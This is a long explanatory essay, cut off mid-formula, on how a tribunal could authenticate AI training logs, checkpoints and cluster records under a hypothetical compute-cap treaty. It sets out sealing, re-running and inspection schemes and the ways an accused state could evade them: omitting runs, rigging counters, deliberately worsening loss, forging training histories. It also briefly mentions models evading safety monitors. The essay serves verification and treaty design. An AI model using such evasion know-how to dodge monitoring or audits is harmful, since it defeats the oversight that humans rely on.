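# Authenticating AI training logs, checkpoints and cluster records as evidence before international tribunals

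## The records and the question before a tribunal

AI training records are the files and measurements that remain after a company or government has trained an AI model. Training turns a neural network, which starts as billions of random numbers called weights, into a model that can write, program or answer questions. Thousands of specialized chips feed the network pieces of text, compare its predictions with the real text, and adjust the weights to make the next predictions slightly better. The whole computation is called a training run, and for the largest models it can take months.

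Governments and AI companies have begun to discuss limits on AI training. If a treaty set such a limit and one state accused another of breaking it, most of the evidence would be on computers belonging to the accused state or its companies. That evidence would consist of ordinary digital files, and the people with the strongest reason to falsify them would have controlled them from the start.

There are four broad views on what should make a tribunal believe the records. States could seal them during the training run so that nobody can rewrite them later. Experts could rerun parts of the computation and check whether they get the same result. Judges could weigh whatever evidence the parties bring, as they see fit. Or states could agree on fixed authentication standards in advance. How well each approach works depends a good deal on what the records are.

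### What a training run leaves behind

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In one training step the model takes in a batch of perhaps several million tokens and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The software then boils the result down to one number, the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the batch, and p is the probability the model gave the correct token, given the ones before it. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. After each step, a routine called the optimizer adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and the next step begins. A large run may repeat this a million times.

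The training log grows by about a line per step. The losses plotted over time form a loss curve, which drops steeply at first and then creeps downward for weeks, with a lot of noise. The log also holds the settings (how far the weights move at each step, how large the batches are), a running count of tokens, error messages and restarts. Restarts are common. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 models on a cluster of about 16,000 chips. After a crash or a sudden jump in the loss, engineers go back to an earlier saved state and sometimes skip the data that seemed to cause the trouble. Their notes on why they did so may be in the log, in a chat channel, or nowhere. A genuine log therefore has gaps, repeated step numbers and odd jumps. A tribunal could not treat these as signs of tampering and, if anything, should be more suspicious of a log from a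 very large run that has none of them.

Checkpoints are saved states of a model in training. A model with 400 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, takes up 0.8 terabytes. To resume training, engineers also need the optimizer's state, which in a common setup adds 12 bytes per weight and brings the total to 5.6 terabytes. A hundred such checkpoints would fill 560 terabytes, so developers have an innocent reason to delete most of them.

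The records also include the data and the order in which the model saw them. Software shuffles the data with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence every time it starts from the same number, called the seed. Someone who has the data, the code and the seed can reconstruct the order, and the seed takes up only a few bytes. Together, the data, code, settings, seeds and checkpoints make up the training transcript, which is the recipe the producer says it used to make the model.

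Cluster records describe the computers, not the model. A job scheduler, the program that allocates machines to users, records who ran each job, on which machines, and when it started and ended. Chip telemetry consists of readings of the chips' temperature, power draw and workload. Network equipment measures the traffic between machines, which comes in pulses during a large run because the chips must exchange updates at every step. Meters record electricity use.

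| Record | Usual holder | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Training log | Developer | 40 megabytes for a million steps, at ten 4-byte numbers a step; more with error messages |
| Checkpoint (400 billion weights) | Developer, on its own or rented storage | 0.8 terabytes for the weights, 5.6 with optimizer state |
| Training data | Developer | 4 terabytes per trillion tokens, at 4 bytes a token |
| Job schedule | Whoever operates the cluster: the developer or a cloud company | Megabytes |
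| Chip telemetry | Cluster operator | About 140 gigabytes a day for 10,000 chips, at 20 readings per chip per second |
| Network traffic | Cluster operator; telecom carriers for outside links | Gigabytes for summaries; full copies are too large to keep |
| Power readings | Cluster operator and electricity supplier | About 35,000 readings a year from a meter that records every 15 minutes |

Who holds a record matters as much as its size. A developer's own software writes the training log, usually as plain text or a simple database that any engineer with access can edit. A cloud company or electricity supplier has less reason to lie for the developer and may be in another country, but that advantage disappears if the accused state owns the supplier or can give it orders. Records from outside the developer are also the least specific. A power meter can show that a building drew 30 megawatts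 in March, but not which model the chips were training or whether they were training anything.

### An invented dispute, and four ways to attack a record

An imaginary treaty forbids any training run of more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication on a chip. State B declares that it trained a model with 400 billion parameters (also called weights) on 35 trillion tokens, using 20,000 chips, and maintains that the run stayed under the cap. State A alleges that the run used 70 trillion tokens and exceeded the cap. State B offers its training log, checkpoints and cluster records to support its declaration.

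State A could attack that evidence in four different ways. People tend to confuse them by using words like "genuine" or "verified" without saying which one they mean.

State A might object that the log belongs to a different run. State B may have trained a second, smaller model and handed over that model's log under the larger model's name. Every line in the log could be true, and the log could be unaltered. State A is disputing the log's *authenticity*, which means whether a record is what its producer says it is.

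Or the log might be the right one, but an engineer has cut its token counts in half. That is a failure of *integrity*, which means that a record is unchanged since a given moment. If the engineer altered the log in June and State B sealed it in July, the log has had integrity since July, but its token counts are still false.

*Accuracy* is whether the record was correct when the software or meter made it. A badly calibrated power meter produces readings that are authentic and unaltered but wrong. So does a token counter that resets to zero after each restart, which could be an innocent programming mistake. A state that wanted to cheat could also build in such a fault from the beginning, without ever needing to edit a file.

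Finally, State B's records might be authentic, intact and accurate but cover only part of what happened. Suppose the run stopped at 35 trillion tokens on the declared cluster, and engineers carried the last checkpoint to another site and continued training there. *Completeness* means that the records cover everything that was run. It is the hardest of the four to establish, because studying the submitted files cannot prove that no others exist. Omission is also probably the most attractive way to cheat for a state that has exceeded a cap, because leaving out a true record takes less work than inventing a false one that agrees with all the rest.

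### Hash, commitment and chain of custody

Three tools come up constantly in this field, and all of them bear mainly on integrity.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common function SHA-256 takes a file of any size, from a one-line note to a 5.6-terabyte checkpoint, and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. Opposing experts can each hash their copy and learn within hours, even for a very large file, whether the copies are identical. However, a hash does not show whether the contents of a log are true.

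A commitment is a hash that one party hands over early, before it has any reason to change the record. The other party learns nothing about the content, but when the record comes out later it can recompute the hash and see whether this is the file that existed on the day. One refinement is necessary for short records. If State B committed to a single power reading, State A could simply hash every plausible reading until one matched. So the committing party adds a long random number r to the record m and hands over

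c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. It reveals r and m together when the time comes. The commitment fixes what State B can later produce as the record from that date. It does not stop State B from committing to a lie, or from never committing to the log of a run it wants to hide.

Chain of custody, an older method that needs no mathematics, is the documented history of who held an item of evidence and what they did to it. It records, for example, which investigator copied which disk, on what day, in whose presence, and where the copy went next. For digital files, good practice is to compute a hash at every handover. The method is weak in a treaty case because the documented chain normally begins when an investigator takes possession, and by then State B may have had sole control of the files for a year.

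### Who would hear the case

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court in The Hague, decides disputes between states only where both have consented. They can consent through a clause in the treaty, an agreement about one particular case, or standing declarations that accept the court's jurisdiction. Its hearings are normally public, which makes it harder to keep exhibits such as a valuable model's weights confidential.

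An arbitral tribunal is more flexible because the two states choose the arbitrators and can write their own rules on secrecy and technical experts. The treaty could also set up its own inspection body. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and whose Board of Governors can find a state in breach of its safeguards obligations and report it to the UN Security Council. Such a body would not be a court, but it might have people inside the data center before any dispute began, and a court could later use what they collected.

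For digital evidence, though, the main comparison is with criminal courts such as the International Criminal Court and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They try individuals rather than states, for crimes like murder and persecution, but prosecutors have brought them intercepted calls, satellite images and social media videos. Defense lawyers have objected to such evidence, and judges have had to explain in writing what they accepted and why. In 2017, for example, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, that drew on videos of killings posted online.

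The comparison has limits. A criminal court can send someone to prison, and its standard of proof reflects that. The more important difference for training records is that a war-crimes prosecutor often works with material that witnesses, bystanders or other governments recorded, while in the invented case the accused made and stored the records and chooses which ones to hand over.

### No such treaty yet

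As of early December 2026, no treaty caps AI training runs, and no AI treaty sets up a tribunal to hear disputes between states. No international court or tribunal has ruled on training logs, checkpoints or cluster records. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves disputes to negotiation or any other peaceful means the parties choose.

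In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Because the accord is a promise by companies to one government, a company's breach would not give any state a treaty claim against another.

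In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Burnham hopes for a deal among the G20 countries in 2027, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. These elements include neither a cap on training nor a court. But independent checks would need records, so the question of authentication could arise under the Compact well before anyone takes a case to an international tribunal.

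### Limits on compute, limits on loss

The cap in the invented treaty counts operations. Real laws have used a threshold of 10^26, which may already be too high to catch much. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reported that McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, and that Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold to 10^25. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. That seems right about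 the threshold itself. A lower cap is easy to write into a treaty, but a smaller run needs fewer chips or fewer days, and it is harder to distinguish in power readings and job schedules from everything else a data center does.

OpenAI has suggested measuring something else. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist that appeared on 22 November, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity comes straight from the loss:

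perplexity = e^L

A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 7.4 tokens. A loss of 1.9 gives a perplexity of about 6.7. Loss and perplexity determine each other, and Pachocki treats them as equivalent. Under the proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

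In the dispute between State A and State B, the loss curve is supporting evidence about how many tokens the model was trained on. If states ever wrote a perplexity limit into a treaty, the loss itself would be restricted, and a difference of a few hundredths could decide the case. But an expert with the right checkpoint, the tokenizer and an agreed test text can recompute the loss without repeating the training.

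The parties would first have to agree on the text. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but objected that scores vary with the data and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. For example, if a new tokenizer covers the same text with 20 percent fewer tokens, and the model predicts the text as a whole equally well, the loss per token rises by 25 percent. A treaty could deal with that by measuring loss per byte of text.

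Other objections are harder to resolve through drafting. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised loss as a research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach the model to solve problems and write code. According to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a pretraining loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, and scored 137. A limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also fears that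 such a limit would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which may make models more likely to depart from human intentions.

The remaining drawback, and the most important for evidence, is that the figure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training methods so that the loss is worse but the model is no weaker, and so stay under a limit while giving up almost nothing. Lower loss means a better predictor, so a developer evading the limit would try to make its model look worse than it is.

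A developer that did this would not need to forge anything. Its log could be authentic, intact, accurate and complete, and an expert who recomputed the loss from the checkpoint would get the same number. The fault would lie in the choice of what to measure, which authentication cannot fix. According to Faisal, Kaplan's own remedy is to track several measures together, including overall capability after training and whether a model can evade safety monitors, and to place outside auditors inside the labs to verify them. Those auditors could also see training records as the run produces them, before a dispute gives anyone a reason to change them.

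## Sealing records while the run is under way

A developer seals its records by handing over commitments to them while the run is still under way. This offers much of the protection of an auditor inside the lab without requiring one. On a strict view, a tribunal should believe a training record only if someone outside the owner's control held its hash at the time.

Sealing records during a run makes them harder to forge, because the forger doesn't yet know what a false record will need to explain. Suppose State A accuses State B in 2029 over a run that ended in 2027. By then State B knows the exact charge and has probably worked out what evidence State A has, such as satellite pictures of the cooling equipment or a defector's account. It has also had two years and a large cluster with which to produce a log that fits. If State B had been handing over hashes every day in 2027, it would have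 had to settle on its lie before it knew the charge or the evidence.

Examiners' methods also improve after the evidence is fixed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that a state must commit to its account of a run before it knows which tests the inspectors will apply. Inspectors can therefore keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods.

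Honest states benefit too. If State B is innocent, it has no good way to prove in 2029 that it did not alter its log. Hashes that State A has held since 2027 would provide that proof.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest seal for a log is a hash chain. The software hashes the first line. It then joins that hash to the second line and hashes the two together, and carries on in the same way:

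hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

Each hash now depends on every line before it. If an engineer later halves the token count at step 400,000 of a million-step log, the hash at that step and every later hash will change. Swapping two lines has the same effect, so the chain reveals changes to the order of the lines as well as to their content.

However, the engineer can recompute the remaining 600,000 hashes in about a second on a laptop, so a chain kept only on the developer's own computers can't rule out tampering by the developer. The chain becomes useful once someone else holds one of the hashes. If State B sent State A the hash for step 500,000 on 3 March, any later change to the first 500,000 lines will produce a different hash.

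Even if a tribunal wants to see only one entry in a chain, such as line 400,000, an expert needs every later line to check it against the final hash, and State B may consider many of those lines secret. A Merkle tree avoids the need for those later lines. The software hashes every entry separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats these two steps until a single hash, called the root, remains.

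With eight entries this takes three rounds of pairing. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree, State B produces the entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The expert then computes:

a = H(entry 3)

b = H(a ‖ hash of entry 4)

c = H(hash of entries 1–2 ‖ b)

root = H(c ‖ hash of entries 5–8)

If the result equals the root that State A has held since the run, entry 3 was in the tree. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so State B can prove that a line was in a log of a million with 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The other lines stay secret as long as each one includes the random number that any short commitment needs.

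*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's federal office for information security, applies the idea to an entire run. The tree contains the network's layout, the training procedure, hashes of the data, the order in which the model saw them, and the weights at each checkpoint. The developer signs the root. A checker can later ask for two neighboring checkpoints and the data used between them, and confirm that all of it belongs to the tree before re-running that stretch.

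### Timestamps and public logs

A root is much more useful as evidence if the tribunal knows when it existed. A timestamp authority, which may be a company or a public body, can supply the date. The developer sends it only a hash, so the authority never sees the file. The authority adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result as a token. To sign, it uses a secret key to compute a number that anybody can check with the matching public key.

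The token shows that the file existed by that time, but not when it was made, so State B could get a stamp in March for a log it made up in January. Showing that the file was made after a certain date takes more work, such as feeding a fresh random number from State A into the run. A dishonest timestamping authority could also put an old date on a new file.

Public append-only logs reduce that dependence by letting anyone inspect the records. The best-known example involves the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued such certificates. Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates companies issue. A site's owner can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested, although the logs don't prevent anyone from issuing them.

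Each log is a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly publishes a signed root. When the log has grown, anyone can ask for a short proof, made up of a few hashes, that the new tree still contains the old one unchanged. An operator that had deleted an entry could not produce that proof. An operator might still show State A one tree and the tribunal another, so independent watchers need to compare the roots they receive.

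*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes signing AI models and recording the signatures in a public log. Its tool builds on Sigstore, a service that already does this for open-source software. A publisher logs in with an ordinary account and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The publisher then signs the model's hash with a one-time key and files the signature in the log, which returns a Merkle proof.

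On the most powerful machine tested, hashing a 1-terabyte file took 800 seconds, compared with 4,151 seconds to save it. At that rate, hashing one of State B's full 5.6-terabyte checkpoints would take about 75 minutes. The software can also cut a file into pieces and hash them separately, so several machines could share the work. The time needed is therefore not much of an objection to sealing. Developers' habits may be a bigger obstacle. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, developers use the signing feature on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, for fewer than 2 percent of the models there. A treaty would probably have to make sealing compulsory.

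The tool is meant to protect users from someone who swaps an honest publisher's model for another, but in a treaty case the publisher is the suspect. State B could seal both a true log and a doctored one, then years later open whichever suited it. A public log helps because everyone can count the entries, and a treaty could require State B to open or explain each one.

### Shavit's snapshots

All these methods let the developer choose what to seal. In 2023, Shavit proposed removing that choice by having the chips do the sealing. At random moments, software built into each AI chip would pause the chip, copy the model weights in its memory (usually a small part of the model) to the owner's storage, and hash the copy. The hash would either stay on the chip, in memory that only this software could write to, or go to a server that the inspectors trusted. The timing would have to be random because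 an owner who knew the schedule could load the weights of an innocuous model just before each snapshot.

For every hash, the owner would have to declare a matching training transcript and show that the training it describes produces the hashed weights. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, check the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

The sample can be small because a large run occupies so many chips for so long. Shavit assumed that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, and that inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. If the owner has 100,000 chips and the run takes 1.27 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the cap in the invented treaty, about 60 chip inspections a year are enough. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with 3.14 × 10^23 operations, would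 take 24,300 inspections a year. A treaty that lowered its cap would therefore need many more inspectors.

These figures assume a run that reaches at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from before the threshold doesn't prove a violation, since the owner might have stopped there. The run that State A alleges in State B's case is smaller than the figures assume. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which puts that run at 1.7 × 10^26 operations, and only the last 0.7 × 10^26 would leave incriminating snapshots. By Shavit's formula, finding one among 100,000 chips would take about 110 inspections a year.

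The scheme relied on chips to verify their own software, and hardware specialists generally accept that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat such mechanisms. Shavit counted on inspectors to find the physical damage from tampering afterwards. The scheme also needed security features that many chips in use in 2023 lacked.

### Cankaya's network taps

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes sealing records at the cable instead of on the chip. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It assumes two rival states with the best hackers in the world.

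The design starts with network taps, devices that receive a copy of everything passing along a cable. State A's taps sit where a group of State B's AI servers connects to the outside. Each tap gathers the traffic into bundles, then hashes and signs each bundle. It cannot distinguish a user's question from part of a file, and nobody can reprogram it.

The signed hashes leave through a fiber that splits in two, so both states receive the same hashes, and each records when they arrive. The tap does not add timestamps, because a dishonest tap could hide stolen information in their last digits. State B recomputes every hash from its own copy of the traffic to check that nothing but the hashes is leaving the building. It stores the traffic itself and keeps a manifest listing what it claims each stretch of traffic was.

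State A later picks some of the hashes at random, perhaps after several years. State B must bring the matching traffic into a closed evaluation room on its own premises, where machines compare it with the hashes and repeat the computation. If State B cannot produce matching data, it fails the check. State A never receives the weights, the training data or the users' conversations, even in encrypted form. Because the checks can come so late, any cheating must also escape detection by analysis software that has not been written when the cheating takes place.

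If a share p of the records is false and State A checks n of them at random, and each check reliably exposes a false record, its chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 checks, State A has a 95 percent chance of catching a state that falsifies 1 percent of its records. With 3,000 checks, it has the same chance of catching one that falsifies 0.1 percent. The total number of records makes no practical difference to these odds. Sampling therefore suits a case about a big secret training run, which would fill a noticeable share of the traffic or computation. It works much less well against a few altered entries. In Berghoff's example, a checker re-runs 50 of the 2,500 stretches between checkpoints, and an attacker who has falsified five of them escapes detection about nine times out of ten.

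Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to designing a single monitoring chip that both states trust. Each state would have to be sure that the chip contained no hidden flaw introduced by the designer, the factory or the rival's intelligence service, and there is no accepted way to prove that about any electronic device. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

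Each state trusts only its own devices. In the evaluation room, machines from both states and a third party receive the same inputs, and no result leaves until their outputs agree. The only parts both states have to trust are fiber splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures, none of which contain digital logic. A basic splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

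For a cap on training, though, the design is unfinished. It works most easily for models that are answering users, because a few hundred chips can do that alone. In a training run, thousands of chips exchange updates at every step, so the tapped boundary would have to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps would have to handle the far heavier traffic inside it. Engineers are still testing whether simple splitters work at those speeds. One component, a hardwired filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic, does not exist yet.

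### What a seal proves

Suppose State A holds the hashes from State B's run, a timestamp authority has confirmed their dates, and State B produces files that match. The tribunal then knows that State B had exactly these files when it sealed them and has not reordered the entries since. It also knows that the files were created no later than the confirmed dates.

Sealing does not show that the entries are true, since a rigged token counter would produce a false log that is still perfectly sealed. Berghoff describes a case very close to State A's allegation. A developer could report an ordinary number of training steps between two checkpoints when there were many more, and a checker can rule that out only by re-running the training between them. Taps help somewhat because they seal what went down a cable rather than what the developer's software wrote, but the manifest is still State B's own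 description.

The tribunal also does not know whether anything ran elsewhere. A gap in a numbered series of hashes is easy to spot, but a data center that State B never declared produces no series. Shavit proposed addressing this with a register of who owns every AI chip, starting at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips. The register would be a separate monitoring system, and the tribunal could not use a seal to check whether it works.

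### When the accused owns the building

State B owns the data center, its power supply and the surrounding land, so State A's lawyers could reasonably question whether hashes from a device in the data center's basement are outside State B's control.

Cankaya proposes several layers of protection. Each tap would ideally consist of several simple devices from different supply chains, which compute the same hashes and check one another. To forge a record, State B would have to take over all of them at once and make them send believable hashes. If State B switched them off, State A would notice because it expects a constant stream. Cameras, sensors or guards would track who enters the building and which machines they touch. Inspectors would also pick parts at random and could take them to a laboratory without warning.

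The defenders have an advantage because State B wants to cheat and still look compliant. It has to get past every layer every time, because State A needs to catch it only once. But Cankaya admits that State B could build a replica of the whole system and practice on it in secret.

This seems a fairly good answer for a building that State B has opened to inspection. But State B has to accept State A's equipment, and probably its people, in or around its most valuable data centers, and it can end the arrangement at any time by sending the guards home. The old hashes would still be useful, but the tribunal would have to decide how to interpret the expulsion. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt in itself, as in a financial audit, but judges may want to hear State B's reasons first.

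False alarms are a more ordinary problem. A file may not match its hash because somebody edited it or because a faulty disk flipped a single bit, and the mismatch looks the same either way. Cankaya wants the two states to test the system until they know its typical faults, and to agree in advance on the steps of an investigation. Otherwise State B can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or State A can call every malfunction a breach.

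### Seals that have to last twenty years

International cases are slow. Bosnia and Herzegovina filed its genocide case at the International Court of Justice in 1993 and received its judgment in 2007. A court might well examine the seals on a 2026 training run in 2046.

An engineer who wanted to seal evidence in 1993 might have chosen MD5, then a new hash function. In 2004, while the Bosnian case was still pending, Chinese researchers produced pairs of different files with the same MD5 hash. An ordinary laptop can now do this in seconds. The attack requires the same person to prepare both files. Nobody has a practical way to build a new file that matches an existing MD5 hash, which is reassuring if an investigator hashed a bystander's video. But a state that seals its own records could prepare an honest log and a doctored one with the same hash, and decide years later which to show. No one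 has published such an attack on SHA-256, the function that most sealing schemes would use today.

Signatures can fail too, which puts the date in doubt. RSA, for decades the most common type, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Anyone who manages it can sign in the owner's name, with any date they like. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys themselves (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Standards bodies had retired the shorter keys years before, but if a party offered a tribunal a 2006 timestamp with a 1024-bit signature, the other side could now ask whether somebody had forged it recently.

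On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not named the vulnerable algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the American standards agency, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a common type, in March 2027. Sigstore uses P-256 signatures by default, so a sealing scheme from 2025 may already need replacing.

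Newer schemes can also fail. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes how HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, survived two years of expert review. An Anthropic model then found a weakness in about 60 hours of work, and the designers withdrew the scheme. Signing each root with two schemes that rest on unrelated mathematics would be prudent.

The usual remedy for an aging timestamp is to stamp it again under a new signature scheme before the old one breaks. Suppose an authority stamps State B's root in 2026 with scheme X. In 2031, while X is still sound, an archive sends the root and the old stamp to an authority that uses scheme Y, which stamps both together. In 2040 the archive does the same with scheme Z. A tribunal in 2046 can still trust Z. The Z stamp shows that the Y stamp existed by 2040, before anyone could forge Y, and the Y stamp shows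 that the X stamp existed by 2031, before anyone could forge X. If the archive misses a renewal and the scheme breaks, nobody can repair the sequence.

Renewing a signature takes little work, since the archive handles only a few kilobytes. Replacing a weakening hash function takes more, because somebody has to hash the original files again with a new one. State A never had the files, so State B would have to have kept them all and rehash them under supervision. At the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured, one machine would take about five days to rehash a hundred full checkpoints.

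Renewal also depends on people knowing roughly when a scheme becomes breakable. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. A government with strong models of its own might disclose nothing, and a state accused of training too large a model is quite likely to be such a government.

A treaty can reduce this risk by requiring more than signatures to establish a record's date. State B could deposit each day's root with several other governments or print it in a newspaper. Surety, a timestamping company, began publishing hashes in the *New York Times* in 1995. A forger would then also have to replace the copies of the newspaper held in libraries to backdate a record.

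## Testing a training history by re-running parts of it

Sealing a false token count does not make it true. To check State B's count, an expert can load one of its checkpoints onto a cluster, run the training software on the data that State B says came next, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If it does, State B's account of that stretch is very probably right, regardless of who kept the files or for how long.

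A training history is one of the few kinds of evidence that can be tested by repeating the events it records. A tribunal that doubts the minutes of a meeting, for example, cannot hold the meeting again. A training step can be repeated because it is arithmetic. The state of the run after the step depends only on the state before it, the batch of data, the settings and pseudo-random numbers generated from the seed, so anyone who has all of these can repeat the step.

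On this view, a training history needs little outside evidence to authenticate it. To invent one, State B would have to produce a long series of checkpoints, each with 400 billion weights, that follow from one another by the stated arithmetic and end at the model State B actually uses. The obvious way to get such a series is to do the training. The judges would not have to trust State B's engineers, a timestamp authority or a device in the basement. Experts for both sides could re-run the same stretch and, if they disagreed, run it again in front of the tribunal. In principle, the method also works on runs that nobody sealed, which probably include most of the training companies have done so far.

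### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea of re-running parts of a training history into a procedure. It was meant for disputes over stolen models, in which two companies claim the same model and a legal body has to decide which of them trained it. The company that trained the model can produce checkpoints saved during training, while a thief who copied only the finished model has none.

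The prover, the party making the claim, saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings, a list of the data in each batch, and hashes of that data. The verifier, the party checking the claim, first checks that the starting weights resemble random draws from the distribution the prover names. If the model started from an older model, the prover must also supply that model's history. The verifier then re-runs the stretches with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data and measures how far the results are from the reported checkpoints. A history passes if every distance is below a set tolerance. Jia and colleagues suggest that a law could fix both the tolerance and the number of re-runs.

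They tried this on two image classifiers, and scaled the error so that 1 was the distance between two models trained separately from different starting weights. Re-running a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Re-running the entire training of the smaller classifier, from the same starting weights and with the data in the same order, gave 0.955. A verifier would have learned almost nothing from this complete re-run, because tiny differences between two honest runs had grown until the final models were nearly unrelated. The verifier therefore has to re-run training one stretch at a time, starting each stretch from the prover's own checkpoint.

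*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers found forged histories could pass these checks using less computing power than honest training. Proof-of-Learning also rests on the assumption that the forger is a thief who wants to save computing power. State B has 20,000 chips and may be willing to use as much computing power on a false history as it used to train the model.

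### Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's two conditions

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the harder case of a prover that may misreport its training. It proposes a way for inspectors to test the transcripts that chip owners declare, a problem Shavit's snapshot scheme had left open. The prover hands over a complete training transcript, and the verifier must decide whether training on the declared data produced the final model. The paper calls this problem Proof-of-Training-Data. One use it lists is enforcing a rule on total compute, where a prover would want to report less training than it did, as State A accuses State B of doing.

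A sound method has to meet two conditions. *Faithfulness* means that the reported checkpoints came from training on the reported data. *Uniqueness* means that the prover cannot find a different set of data and settings that would also produce the same final weights. Without uniqueness, State B could claim that its random starting weights happened to match those of the finished model and that it did no training. Inspectors could not disprove this by re-running the training, because the reported history would contain no steps to re-run.

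The main test of faithfulness is re-running. For a segment of training between checkpoints Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ, the verifier starts from Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the declared data, and arrives at its own result, Ŵᵢ. The reproduction error is

e = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

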